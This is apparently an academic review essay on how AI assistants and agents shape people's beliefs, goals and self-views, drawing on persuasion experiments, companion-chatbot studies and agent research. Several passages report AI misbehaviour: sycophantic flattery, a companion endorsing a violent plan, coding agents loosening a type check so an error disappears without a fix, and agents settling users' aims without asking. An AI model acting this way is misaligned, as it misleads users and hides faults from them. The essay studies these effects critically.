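Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a static message for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the message moved opinions by about seven points and a conversation by about ten, so the static message could produce roughly two-thirds of the effect. Between 36% and 42% of the shift produced by conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

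Otherness could have added at most the remaining three points or so over a written message, unless some other difference worked against the conversation. It may well account for little of that gain. A nine-minute conversation contains far more material than a 200-word message, and it lets the model answer each person's objections. A good searchable reference book could do some of this without seeming like someone.

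Other results also suggest that the arguments accounted for most of the persuasion. Of the eight instructions tested, the one to provide facts and evidence was the most effective. With this instruction, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the others. Across the study, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims may not have caused this increase, because the researchers randomly assigned instructions rather than numbers of claims, and a reply full of facts may also seem more confident. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

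A personal approach did not work best, although one would expect it to if people were persuaded because they felt listened to. Information about the participant added less than half a point. Telling the model to use deep canvassing, in which a canvasser listens without judging and exchanges personal experiences with a voter, worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. Deep canvassing may work only when the canvasser has real experiences to share.

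However, these were short conversations between strangers, about issues the participants had not chosen. An AI companion that someone has talked to for months might persuade differently, because the person feels loyal to it or doesn't want to disappoint it. Researchers could test this by keeping the arguments the same and varying only the cues that make the AI seem like someone, such as a name, a memory and the word "I". They could also have other people read transcripts of the conversations. If the readers' opinions changed as much as the participants' did, being personally addressed would have added nothing to the persuasion.

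The two versions of GPT-4o are also relevant to Lange's argument. They had the same name and were about the same size, but OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage, and the newer one was clearly more persuasive. A company can therefore change how strongly its assistant influences people's opinions without changing anything they would notice. In the Day study, participants who sensed a change in strategy sometimes thought Day was "having an off day".

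### An other who never resists

In the persuasion experiments, the models generated arguments for a position whether or not the participant liked it. In everyday use, an assistant's replies are more likely to agree with the user. Raters tend to prefer replies that support their view, so training on their ratings can produce *sycophancy*, a tendency to confirm and flatter. Farah might get a reply on Monday that calls her hesitation wise, then one on Tuesday praising her courage.

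*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026) examines news reports about people who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. In one of the best-known cases, Jaswant Singh Chail tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow in 2021 after a Replika companion had called the plan "very wise". Nielsen and Osler doubt that such cases amount to a new illness. The label "AI psychosis" covers very different conditions, and delusions about machines are old. In 1810, a patient named James Tilly Matthews was convinced that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him. Given how many people use chatbots, there would also probably be many more cases if chatbots could cause psychosis in healthy people.

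Nielsen and Osler propose a change that they think may be new, *existential drift*, which affects a person's sense of what is real and ordinary, not just particular beliefs. They consider it deeper than the "epistemic drift" that Morrin and colleagues had described, in which a person gradually loses confidence in commonly accepted knowledge.

Their argument starts from the *lifeworld*, which is what Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, called the familiar world that people take for granted. Someone who sees a chair assumes without thinking that others could see it too. Other people help maintain this shared world because they see things from their own position and sometimes contradict us. A chatbot has no position of its own, but its replies can make a person feel seen and understood, so the person may take its agreement as confirmation from another being. If this goes on long enough,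 a very private view of things can come to feel normal.

The person might notice a growing distance between the world they share with the chatbot and the one around them, or they might notice nothing because the chatbot's companionship hides the isolation that would otherwise have warned them. Nielsen and Osler compare this to what happens in a cult, though a cult has other members. They admit their account is speculative, and they expect little effect on most users, for whom a chatbot is one voice among many. People who are isolated or already unwell would be at greater risk.

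The interviews with users provide a test of parts of this argument. Many interviewees kept in mind that the chatbot was artificial, but this protects them only from mistaking it for a person. The chatbot can still shape their sense of what is ordinary. Just as an audience can cry over a film without believing in its characters, someone can know that they are talking to software and still come to accept its account of their marriage as the normal one.

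The premise that a chatbot never resists is easier to challenge. Day changed the subject, refused some requests and pressed people who gave evasive answers. One participant said that ChatGPT "just agrees with me and then I continue to spiral", whereas Day had broken off a complaint by saying it was more curious about something else. How much a chatbot resists evidently depends on its design. Nielsen and Osler could reply that Day only interrupted the complaint, without judging whether it was justified. That is a fair point, but an interruption may still stop a spiral even if it cannot correct a mistake.

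Their claim about other people has better support. In the second stage of the Day interview, participants saw how Day talked with strangers, which a private conversation can't show. Some needed to see it take a similar approach with others before they began to question what had seemed to be a personal understanding of them.

The study also suggests how someone might lose that outside view. Four participants told Day things more easily because it would not judge them. One described relationship problems that she hid from her friends so they would not think badly of her. Telling Day may have been a relief, but friends who have not heard the story cannot say that it sounds one-sided. Lange cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which one in three had chosen an AI companion over a person for a serious conversation.

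None of the 22 participants reported anything resembling a loss of shared reality. But this was a mild test, because they used the chatbot for only a month, it sometimes resisted, and they had studies, jobs and friends. Evidence on longer and heavier use is hard to interpret. Lange cites work by Fang and colleagues that links extended use to emotional dependence, but people who are already struggling may use chatbots more. A study of adolescents that Yun and colleagues mention is consistent with this, since mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health.

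If Nielsen and Osler are right, how long someone spends with a chatbot should matter less than whether they discuss the same things with other people. Researchers could ask users about this directly. They could also ask friends or relatives to describe a situation the user has discussed with the chatbot, and see whether their accounts and the user's diverge over several months. Farah could do something similar by telling her partner what the assistant said about the move and listening to the answer.

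## What changes when it works unnoticed or acts for people?

Farah remembers her conversation with the assistant, so she can tell her partner what it said. Walter took his mail program's summary for the employer's own message, so he can't tell anyone that software wrote it. People also stop noticing an assistant when they hand it a task and come back once the work is done. In both cases, the software settles questions that the person never discussed with it.

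### Surroundings that respond

A boiler, a background technology in Ihde's sense, warms everyone in the house alike. An assistant built into a mail program selects what an individual reader sees first, and similar software can sort that person's search results or suggest the next action on a phone. In 2018, before such products took their present form, Aydin and colleagues argued that surroundings that sense people and act on them need their own category.

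Their example is a care home where people with Alzheimer's disease wear radio tags in their clothes. Sensors read the tags to determine which doors open for each resident. Residents can walk around the house freely without getting lost outside. But the doors also affect whom they meet and what they do all day, so the system's influence extends well beyond the moment someone tries to open a door.

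Aydin and colleagues call this *immersion* and write it as human ↔ technology/world. The slash comes from Ihde's background relation, and the double arrow means that the system is also directed at the person, detecting and acting on them. As with brain implants, users don't experience most of this. A resident notices a door that will not open, but not the sensor or the people who chose which doors to lock.

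Walter and his mail program may also influence each other. If the program selects details based on what he has opened before, his habits help determine what his next summary includes. Two colleagues could then receive the same message but start with different ideas of what it is about, and neither would have a reason to compare summaries.

In *A Postphenomenological Guide to AI Regulation*, Wellner (2024) goes further and reverses Ihde's arrow, so that it points from the algorithm to the person. Wellner renames the background relation "background collection" and writes it as (I ←) algorithm → dataset. The person is now in parentheses because they have receded and the data have become the important part.

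One of Wellner's examples is Smart Compose, a Gmail feature that suggests text. When users typed that they were meeting an investor, it offered "Do you want to meet him?" and never "her". People sent emails containing such suggestions, and the system learned from those emails. Google responded by stopping the suggestions in sentences where gender mattered. Wellner treats the feature as a kind of conversation partner, but after this change it fits the background relation better, because people who typed such sentences saw no suggestion and couldn't tell that one was missing.

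Wellner calls the new balance between people and AI *relegation*, "a kind of delegation that is imposed on the end user". The term fits Walter well, since the software does part of his reading although he never asked it to. Wellner adds that the end user cannot resist, which is true of an applicant whose CV a screening program rejects. That is too strong for Walter, who can read the whole message and could probably turn the summaries off, though people can change a default setting only once they realize there is one.

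Some effects reach people who don't use an assistant. Lennerfors and Laaksoharju suspected, though they presented no data, that chatbots could make people generally mistrust written text. If so, readers might stop valuing polished prose as a sign of effort, and a person who wrote every word of a careful letter might get less credit for it. Experiments by Röttger and colleagues showed that AI can also influence readers who suspect nothing.

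### From a vague wish to a finished task

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by opening web pages, editing files or sending messages. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that a short instruction leaves an agent discretion at every stage, from interpreting and planning the task to carrying it out and reporting on it.

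Suppose Ingrid, who has accepted her new job, types, "Find me a place near the office, not too expensive, and book some viewings for Saturday." The table shows the task from request to result.

| Step | What Ingrid left open | How the agent might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the request | what kind of home she wants | a one-bedroom flat, not a room in a shared house |
| Setting limits | what "near" and "not too expensive" mean | 30 minutes by bus and a third of her salary |
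| Searching | where to look | two large listing sites |
| Ranking | what matters most within the limits | quiet streets before lively ones |
| Writing to landlords | how to present her | as a professional who wants a long lease |
| Reporting | which alternatives she should hear about | three flats, with no mention of the rest |

Ingrid knows roughly what she can pay and would notice if the rents were too high. But she has not considered whether she wants to live with other people in a city where she knows nobody, and the agent settles that question in its first step without asking her. On Saturday she sees three quiet flats, takes the brightest, and may tell her friends that she wanted a quiet place of her own. She would be sincere, but she did not have that aim when she typed the request.

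A human letting agent would also fill gaps, but would probably ask a few questions first. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on tasks with missing information, found that they seldom asked for clarification when the constraints were unclear. It recommends that users state in advance what an agent may access and which changes need approval. This protects the limits Ingrid knows she has, but does not help with questions that have not occurred to her.

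In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), 289 American adults considered 45 everyday and work tasks, and in their written answers they favored letting AI do much of a task while they kept oversight or the final decision. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) likewise found that users often tolerated imperfect results, but not unauthorized actions that were irreversible or visible to others. Following these preferences would protect Ingrid when the agent writes to landlords or is about to sign a lease. It would protect her less during the first four steps, when the agent settles most of her aims and nothing irreversible happens.

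If Ingrid had searched for herself, some of the open questions might have come up. Aydin and colleagues describe the archaeologist Lambros Malafouris's account of a potter, whose intention takes shape as the hands respond to the clay and is not complete in the head before the work begins. Scrolling through listings for an evening can work the same way. Ingrid might discover that she cares about a balcony, or that a shared kitchen appeals to her. An agent saves her the evening, which she may well prefer, but she also misses the chance to discover what she wants.

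### Where the aim comes from

Verbeek's concept of composite intentionality helps describe what happened to Ingrid. Redaelli (2022), in *Composite Intentionality and Responsibility for an Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that Verbeek connects two senses of intentionality, being directed at reality and intending to act. People can form an intention to act only if they are already directed at reality and have interpreted it, so a technology that changes what they are directed at can change what they intend. The agent selected certain flats, and Ingrid considered those and formed the intention to rent one.

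Redaelli regards the outcome as a product of the combination, not just the sum of a human part and a technical part. This seems right for Ingrid's quiet flat, which neither she nor the developers chose in advance.

In *Intentionality gap and preter-intentionality in generative artificial intelligence*, Redaelli (2025) proposes the term *preter-intentionality*, from the Latin for "beyond", for the way generative AI's behavior incorporates what people intended but also goes beyond it. Redaelli speaks of an "intentionality gap" because it has become hard to trace this behavior back to what developers or users intended.

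Redaelli distinguishes preter-intentional behavior from a mere unintended consequence, and Ingrid's case shows why the distinction is useful. If the agent's messages annoyed a landlord, that would be an unintended consequence. But ranking quiet streets first was part of doing what she asked, because the agent had to rank the flats somehow. A result can also be more intended than it looks. If the company had told the agent to prefer listings from a business partner, the company would have intended exactly that result, though Ingrid would be unable to trace it.

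Other philosophers have coined terms for similar cases. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, place "midtended" creation between what people steer from within and what extends beyond them. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) argues that generative AI increasingly anticipates people's initiatives and so intercepts them. "Intercept" suits the potter's problem because it implies that the person might have arrived at the idea unaided. None of these terms helps us predict when a person will accept an aim that the system supplied and when they will object; for that, we need to observe people at work.

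### Twenty software engineers

Programmers were among the first to delegate long tasks to agents. In *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) studied 20 programmers in three phases. First, five senior engineers described work that depends on knowledge they find hard to put into words, and helped choose a realistic example. Ten junior engineers with at most a year's experience then had 30 minutes to fix a web application that froze without showing an error. They used Cursor, a programming tool with an agent that can either edit code or only answer questions. Finally, five other senior engineers reviewed the juniors' code and messages to the agent.

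Employers often made the first decisions about delegation for the engineers. Some required them to use particular tools, others banned tools or restricted what data they could share, and 16 of the 20 participants said their company pushed them to use AI. This is close to what Wellner calls relegation, although the engineers could still reject what an agent produced.

Within those rules, the seniors said they kept control by deciding what they wanted before they involved the AI. They gave it small pieces of work and insisted on changes small enough to review. Juniors did much the same in code they knew, but their approaches varied widely in unfamiliar code. One compared working with agents to "free-falling", and another trusted Cursor more than their own judgment until they understood the project. But several rejected large edits and demanded smaller ones. One junior stopped the agent when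 its changes began "spiraling", and noted that the fix was three lines long.

A senior engineer's warning shows how a coding agent can decide what an ambiguous instruction means. Programs often declare what type of data each part accepts, and a checker reports an error when the data do not match. An agent told to "fix this type error" may simply loosen the declaration, which removes the message but perhaps not the fault. The instruction did not specify whether the goal was a correct program or just the removal of the error message. An experienced engineer would see the difference, while a novice might be pleased that the error was gone.

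Five juniors repaired all three faults in the application, three repaired two, one repaired one, and one repaired none. The junior who repaired none had mostly asked conceptual questions and later thought they should have used the agent more. Caution therefore meant fewer repairs for this junior, though another who rejected the agent's larger changes finished in 14 minutes. On average, the juniors' confidence in coding without AI fell from 3.9 to 3.3 on a five-point scale. No group worked without an agent, so the difficulty of the task alone may have lowered their confidence.

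The contrast between seniors and juniors is less certain than it looks, because the seniors mostly described their habits, while the juniors worked under time pressure on code they had never seen. Several juniors said they would not have used AI if they had had much more time. The study also dates from the summer of 2025, and agents have changed since. In Reddit posts about agents from January 2025 to June 2026, Mittal and colleagues found that complaints about agents not following instructions or plans fell from about 31% to 21% of reported failures. Following instructions more closely helps when the instructions are clear, but it does not make up for an aim that they leave out.

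### When AI writes the goals

Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, tested what happens when people let AI choose their goals. In early 2026, 470 American adults who had not made New Year's resolutions wrote at least 100 words about their past year. Some, chosen at random, then wrote three personal goals. For the others, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote three goals based on their reflections, and the participants retyped those goals word for word so that both groups did some typing.

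| Measure | Own goals | AI-written goals |
|---|---|---|
| Formal quality, such as being specific and measurable (1–5) | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Feeling that the goals are one's own (1–7) | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| Belief that the goals reflect what one truly wants (1–7) | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Acted on at least two goals within two weeks | 73% | 47% |

People thus received better-formed goals but acted on them less and remembered them less accurately. The loss of ownership was greatest among people with little general confidence in their abilities, who Chi and colleagues think are the most likely to seek such help.

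Chi and colleagues attribute the result to a sense of ownership, which people develop by working out a goal for themselves. But in their statistical model, ownership accounted for only about a third of the difference in action. Another explanation is that the AI often chose the wrong goals, because it had to infer what participants wanted from the next year from what they had written about the past one. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how well the goals fitted each person. Participants also could not edit or refuse a goal, whereas users of a real product could, and the study relied on participants' own reports of what they did.

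Help that leaves the writing to the person has had mixed results. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026), chatbots offered guidance, suggestions or feedback and could make goals more specific, but commitment was higher in the control group. The lower commitment among chatbot users is not necessarily bad, because they may have understood better what their goals would demand. Chi and colleagues also cite a study by Schimpf and colleagues in which an AI coach helped people progress toward career goals more than no support did, but no more than a written questionnaire did.

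These results suggest that people won't simply adopt whatever aims an AI gives them, but participants in the main experiment knew that the AI had written their goals. Ingrid, by contrast, encountered her new aim as a feature of a flat she liked. Similarly, most people in the co-writing studies regarded the finished text as their own, including the assistant's ideas. People may resist an aim presented as a goal but accept the same aim when it is part of something they asked for. An experiment could test this by presenting the same aim in both forms.

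### Finding effects that nobody notices

There is very little direct evidence of how assistants affect people when they work in the background. Aydin and colleagues, Wellner, and Lennerfors and Laaksoharju argue from examples, and none of them measured whether an assistant built into mail, calls or an operating system changes what its users consider important. Interviews alone cannot supply this evidence. If a researcher asked Walter how the summary had affected him, he would probably say that he had read the employer's email.

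Wellner describes an experiment that used another method. Ali and colleagues (2019) placed job advertisements on Facebook, all aimed at the same audience, and counted who saw them. More than 90% of the people who saw advertisements for lumber jobs were men, while more than 65% of those who saw advertisements for janitors were women. A woman who never saw the lumber advertisement could not have told an interviewer that it was missing. The researchers found the difference because they controlled what went into the system and recorded what came out. They did not measure whether anyone's ambitions changed, which would require following the people as well as the advertisements.

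People also forget much of what they do notice. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users of agents to describe a time when one had failed them, and only 36 gave a specific example of the kind the researchers meant. Their answers covered 14 of 23 kinds of failure. When participants read short scenarios, each kind was familiar to at least some of them from experience. Thirteen of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Concrete examples can therefore make interviews much better, but they cannot reveal failures people never noticed, and participants judged the most severe failures to be the hardest to notice.

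Luca Possati argues that AI breakdowns reveal a technology's limits, which suggests that breakdowns are a further source of evidence. One of the junior engineers noticed how much they relied on GitHub's Copilot, another programming assistant, when it stopped working. Yun and colleagues also interpret the reset that erased Day's memory as a breakdown in Heidegger's sense, in which the companion became visible as a research tool. This interpretation is only partly convincing. The participant missed Day as a friend, and people seldom miss a tool that way, so breakdowns may reveal attachment in some cases and dependence in others.

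Accidental breakdowns are a poor sample, however, because they leave out the failures people don't notice. If a summary omits that the salary is negotiable, Walter sees nothing wrong. Researchers could instead switch off the summaries for a randomly chosen half of an office. After a month, they could compare which messages each half had answered first, what people remembered of them and what they considered urgent. Interviews would be more useful then, because the people who had lost their summaries could compare working with and without them.

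## How does it change the way people see themselves?

If Walter's employer switched off his email summaries for a month, Walter might find that he reads his mail less carefully than he thought. He would then have learned something about himself as well as about his messages. Ihde's formulas do not show this kind of effect because their arrows run only from the person toward the world. The philosopher Olya Kudina has proposed a model that includes a path back to the person.

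### The hermeneutic lemniscate

Kudina's *hermeneutic lemniscate* is a model shaped like a figure eight on its side (∞), with the person in one loop, the world in the other, and the technology where the loops cross. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, which Kudina wrote with Anthony Longo, uses the model to explain how people interpret AI. People make sense of a device using their own experience and values, and what they encounter through it changes how they understand themselves. The next time, they interpret both the device and the world a little differently.

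Kudina takes the circular part of this from the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer. Gadamer held that people approach anything new with expectations from their upbringing, language and earlier experience, and need these expectations to understand it. The encounter corrects some of the expectations, and people bring the corrected view to the next encounter. Gadamer's circle includes only the interpreter and what they interpret, and Kudina adds the device between them.

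Her main example is the voice assistant. To hear the local news from Amazon's Alexa, a user has to say a wake word and then a command the device can process. The device combines the request with settings such as the user's location and reads out the news, by default in a female-sounding voice. The listener learns the news but may also absorb an idea of who takes orders from whom.

The effect on self-understanding is easiest to see when the device fails. Voice assistants often misheard people who spoke English as a second language, and Kudina cites research by Wu and colleagues in which these users blamed their own English rather than the software, presumably because they expected a competent speaker to be understood easily. They began to plan their sentences before speaking.

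Users can also act on values they already held. Some people disliked having a microphone that always listens, so they unplugged their smart speaker at certain times of day. Designers built a cover that feeds the speaker noise until the owner says a wake word they have chosen.

Researchers can use the lemniscate to decide where to look, but not to predict how much a person will change or in which direction. Kudina mentions a study by Burton and Gaskin in which adults became frustrated with voice assistants, but barking orders at a device did not make them less polite to other people, so using the assistants seems to have changed them little. Burton and Gaskin suggest that children might be more affected because their habits are less settled.

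Unlike these speakers, an AI assistant can describe its user in words. The user can then read the description and dispute or believe it.

### A portrait drawn from a month of chats

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied how 20 people in their twenties reacted to such a description. The participants had chatted for several weeks with Day, the chatbot from the study of hidden conversational strategies, and nearly all took part in both studies. Day had instructions to be a curious friend, with no mention of values.

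Participants also completed a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It describes 57 people in brief, such as someone who thinks it is important to be wealthy, and participants rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The ratings are used to score 19 values, including achievement, tradition and care for nature.

In a 90-minute interview, participants first explored a map of the topics they had discussed with Day. One said the map let her see herself "from not inside of my head". Others felt exposed or noticed that the map exaggerated whatever they had happened to talk about most.

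Next, four AI personas answered five questions as if they were the participant. One question was about wealth and another was about community versus individual freedom. Each participant had written the other three as questions they would ask a potential friend, such as "What does love mean to you?" Participants rated the answers on the same six-point scale without knowing how the researchers had made each persona.

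| Persona's source | Participants' own questions | All five questions |
|---|---|---|
| The person's chats | 77% | 77% |
| The person's questionnaire scores | 72% | 73% |
| Random values | 54% | 51% |
| The opposite of the person's views | 25% | 35% |

These percentages are average ratings converted from a 1-to-6 scale, so that 0% means "not like me at all" and 100% means "very much like me". For example, an average of 4.83 becomes (4.83 − 1) ÷ 5, or 77%. The 77% does not mean that people agreed with 77% of the answers.

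The wide gap between the first and last personas shows that participants could tell a likeness from its opposite, which is fairly easy. Weeks of conversation gave the first persona only a small advantage over one based on just 19 numbers. Even random values scored about 50%, partly because the answers were agreeable. A persona made from another participant's chats would have shown how much of the likeness fits almost any friendly student. The ratings also combine opinions with style, so a persona could score well by matching a participant's tone while getting their views wrong.

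Finally, a model used the chats to fill in Schwartz's questionnaire on each person's behalf. Its scores for the values had a correlation of about 0.58 with people's own, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relationship. About 64% of its ratings were within one point of the person's, but two random ratings on a six-point scale would be that close 44% of the time.

The results for single values show the same problem. On the freedom to develop one's own ideas, 75% of the model's ratings were within a point of participants' own, but its chance-corrected score was only 0.01. Most participants probably rated this value highly, so the model could come close without using any information about them as individuals. Its chance-corrected scores were higher for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41).

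Participants then compared two charts of their values without knowing which came from their own answers and which from the model. Fifteen of the 20 chose their own chart and five chose the model's.

### What people did with the model's reasons

After the comparison, participants could read the model's explanation for each rating, and some changed their answers. Two realized they had misread questions that the model had interpreted correctly. Another, who had preferred the model's chart, said that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale and that she might be "more opinionated" next time. These people corrected their answers to a questionnaire, but the way they saw themselves may not have changed much.

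Other participants did reconsider something about themselves. One woman had rated care for nature a 5, but the model rated it a 2. She found the difference fair, because she cared about nature but did little to protect it. The model's rating arguably misrepresented what she valued, but it led her to recognize a difference between what she valued and what she did.

A doctoral student's reaction is more troubling. He had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5, but the model rated it 2 because the subject had never come up. "Wait, this one is really true," he said. "I just don't think about it." But people seldom chat about national stability, even if they would be very upset to lose it. The model treated his silence as indifference, and its fluent explanation made him doubt a value he reported earlier.

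The same student thought his chats revealed a wish to be rich, which he had talked himself out of when he chose a PhD. The model may well have been right. We can't tell from his agreement which of the two revisions brought him closer to the truth, since he found both explanations convincing. Yun and colleagues say some participants showed automation bias, a tendency to defer to a machine's judgment, and report that several people noticed it in themselves as it was happening.

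Others did not change their minds. The model gave one woman a 6 for avoiding shame because she had told Day that she was "embarrassed to exist", but she kept her own rating of 3 and said she didn't really care what others thought of her. A man laughed when the model cited his cheap kebab lunch as evidence that wealth did not matter to him. The inference about national security was about as weak as this one, but harder to spot because it sounded reasonable.

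Thirteen participants left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. This is stronger evidence that the portraits were persuasive than that they were accurate. The researchers would have needed to repeat the questionnaire some weeks later to find out whether anyone's view of themselves had changed permanently.

### Asking a model "Who am I?"

People also ask for such portraits on their own, with prompts like "describe me based on all our chats". This is a hermeneutic relation in which people use the assistant to read about themselves rather than some other part of the world. Longo and Kudina divide this process into four movements.

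In the first case, the AI's fluent and usually flattering description moves the user, who feels understood. One person posted on Reddit that ChatGPT's guess about how others would describe them had left them "smiling like an idiot".

In the second movement, the user notices that something in the description doesn't fit and starts to correct it. The blogger Adam Chandler found that ChatGPT's portrait "sounded like me without being about me". The journalist Eric Hal Schwartz asked for an image of his life and had to explain that he was a writer, not a photographer. He compared the process to negotiating his own portrayal.

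In the third movement, users share the result. In the Reddit thread, one person said that ChatGPT's description, "empathetic, thoughtful, occasionally self-critical", was "basically everyone on Reddit". Psychologists call it the Barnum effect when people accept a general description as personal because they fill it with their own experiences. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026) uses this effect to explain why users found meaning in AI horoscopes and similar readings. The readings mostly strengthened what people already believed, and one user put off resigning because the reading matched existing worries.

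Besides generating publicity, sharing lets users check whether a flattering portrait is specific to them. This is hard to tell alone, but a dozen users can find out by comparing their portraits. Participants in the Day agency study made a similar discovery when they read other people's conversations.

In the fourth movement, the exchange becomes habitual. Users learn which prompts work and what tone to expect, while developers may retrain the model on feedback. Longo and Kudina think that people come to interpret themselves in new ways as a result, and that society gradually develops new standards for how a person should come across.

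The evidence for these movements is mostly published anecdotes: a blog post, magazine articles and a Reddit thread, along with a researcher's reflections on writing with GPT-4 and an account of poetry therapy with ChatGPT. The anecdotes make the first three movements easy to recognize. But journalists who try a prompt for an article naturally examine the answer critically and then publish it, so correcting and sharing are probably much more common in this collection than in ordinary use. Someone who reads a portrait, believes it and tells nobody would not appear in it. The fourth movement has the least support, because showing it would require following people over time.

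### Do people hand over introspection?

Longo and Kudina developed this account partly in reply to critics who think algorithms take over the work of knowing oneself. Eran Fisher argued in 2022 that algorithms "bypass" subjectivity, because they compute who someone is and so compete with the person's own critical reflection. Sibichan Joseph wrote in 2025 of a "collapse of introspection", in which people delegate self-reflection to a machine.

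According to Longo and Kudina, Fisher treats identity as a fact that either the person or the algorithm has to find. They follow the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought people show who they are by speaking and acting among others. On this view, a user who corrects a portrait, jokes about it or posts it for discussion is already reflecting, and the model has only provided an occasion for it.

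Some research supports the idea that a poor likeness can make people reflect on themselves. In *Reimagining Personal Data* (2025), a study of AI-generated images based on people's personal data, 12 participants said that images that did not seem to match their data made them see their experiences in a new way. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) examined an AI that rewrote people's statements about themselves in more constructive terms. Participants rated the new versions 1.29 points less true to who they currently were, on a five-point scale. They responded by editing the new versions, for example softening lines that were too positive or too assertive.

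However, some descriptions of a person are easier to correct than others. Schwartz knows what he does for a living, so he can easily correct a mistake about it. But if the assistant tells Farah that she avoids risk, she can check this only against her own sense of who she is, which the description might change. She could object that she is careful only about money and still think of the move as a question of risk rather than of loyalty to her partner. Bhat's writers did something similar when they reworded a suggestion but kept its idea.

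Friends also influence how people understand themselves, and we do not usually say that they end introspection. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) compares chatbots with both diaries and other people. A chatbot can respond to particular points in a story, ask questions and offer interpretations, so it can help shape the story a person tells about their life. This may help a lonely person feel recognized.

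Friends usually know a person from several situations, while a chatbot mainly has what the person has typed. A participant in the Day value study said that if she kept talking about her job, the chatbot's impression of her would be based on her job. Another thought a friend's description has more depth because friends notice how someone reacts to things over time. An assistant that reads its user's calendar and mail would have more information, but it would still lack much of what friends see.

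*From Content to Strategy* (2026) interviewed people who use AI to plan difficult personal conversations and found that their experiences differed widely. Most described benefits such as more courage to express themselves, and some felt that the skills they had learned from the AI had become their own. A few began to doubt themselves, and one sometimes felt that their partner was "dating the AI". Joseph could cite the negative experiences and Kudina the positive ones, but interviews like these cannot show how common either outcome is or whether the AI caused it.

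### What experiments have found

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether an ordinary conversation changes how people describe their values. In a preregistered experiment, 200 American adults wrote advice on three dilemmas. One resembled Farah's, with a better-paid job in another city and a partner who liked where they lived. After each dilemma, participants answered a different third of Schwartz's questionnaire.

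Before giving their second piece of advice, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models' instructions were to help people think without recommending a decision or promoting any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma. Rahman and colleagues measured how much more weight people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, than to social ones, such as tradition and care for others. They then calculated the effect of each model as follows:

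effect = (change in the conversation group) − (change in the reading group)

The conversations moved people toward personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the six-point scale, or roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Most of this shift came from values concerned with success and power. After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. The session typically took less than half an hour, so the shift faded within minutes.

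The questionnaire asks people how much they resemble a portrait, so the shift is a change in how they describe themselves. Because the change was brief, it probably reflects what was on their minds rather than a new view of themselves. It could still matter to someone who accepts a job at the end of the conversation. Participants' ratings of the models did not predict how much their self-descriptions changed, so how much someone likes or trusts an assistant seems to be a poor guide to its influence on them.

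The cause is less certain. A live conversation could raise points that the fixed text left out. Also, no group discussed the dilemma with a person or thought about it alone for the same length of time. Any discussion of a stranger's career might make people think more about success.

Effects on how people describe their values can last longer, at least when someone sets out to produce them. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute intervention that did not involve AI and whose effects researchers could still detect four weeks later.

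In a second experiment, reported in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that people's descriptions of their own personalities moved toward the traits that a chatbot displayed. This is harder to reconcile with Longo and Kudina's reply to the critics. Users can correct a description of them as cautious, but they have no such description to correct if they come to see themselves as more like the chatbot.

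Neither experiment shows whether people can tell a good description of themselves from a bad one. To test this, researchers could ask people to describe themselves, then randomly give each person an accurate portrait based on their own chats, another participant's portrait, or a portrait with one important value changed. A month later, the participants would describe themselves again, and friends who had not seen the portraits would also describe the participants. If people's self-descriptions moved toward the altered portrait as readily as toward the accurate one, Fisher's worry would be well founded. If people rejected the altered value but learned something from the accurate portrait, that would support Longo and Kudina. Responses to other participants' portraits would show how much of the sense of recognition is due to the Barnum effect.

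Joseph's claim is about an ability, so testing it would take a longer trial. One group could talk over personal decisions with an assistant for six months while another kept a diary. Everyone would then explain a difficult choice without help, and judges who did not know which group each person was in would rate how well that person understood their own reasons.

In the portrait experiment, the researchers would have to tell participants afterward which value they had changed. It would be worth checking whether this undoes the effect, because people who wrote with a biased assistant kept their new attitudes even after being told about the bias.

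## What do real conversations show, and when is influence on values a harm?

Records of ordinary conversations show what people ask for when no experimenter has set them a task, topic or assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which holds the data.

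### Rating conversations that nobody reads

Sharma and colleagues wanted to know how often a conversation could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really theirs, or act against their values. They illustrate these three axes with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could distort this person's beliefs by convincing them that the land is only scrub. It could distort their value judgment by pressing them, without their noticing, toward the view that economic needs outweigh the forest. Or the person could understand the facts and hold to their own values, but submit a public comment, written by the assistant, that does not express their position.

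Losing a skill does not in itself count as a harm. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still act on their values just as well.

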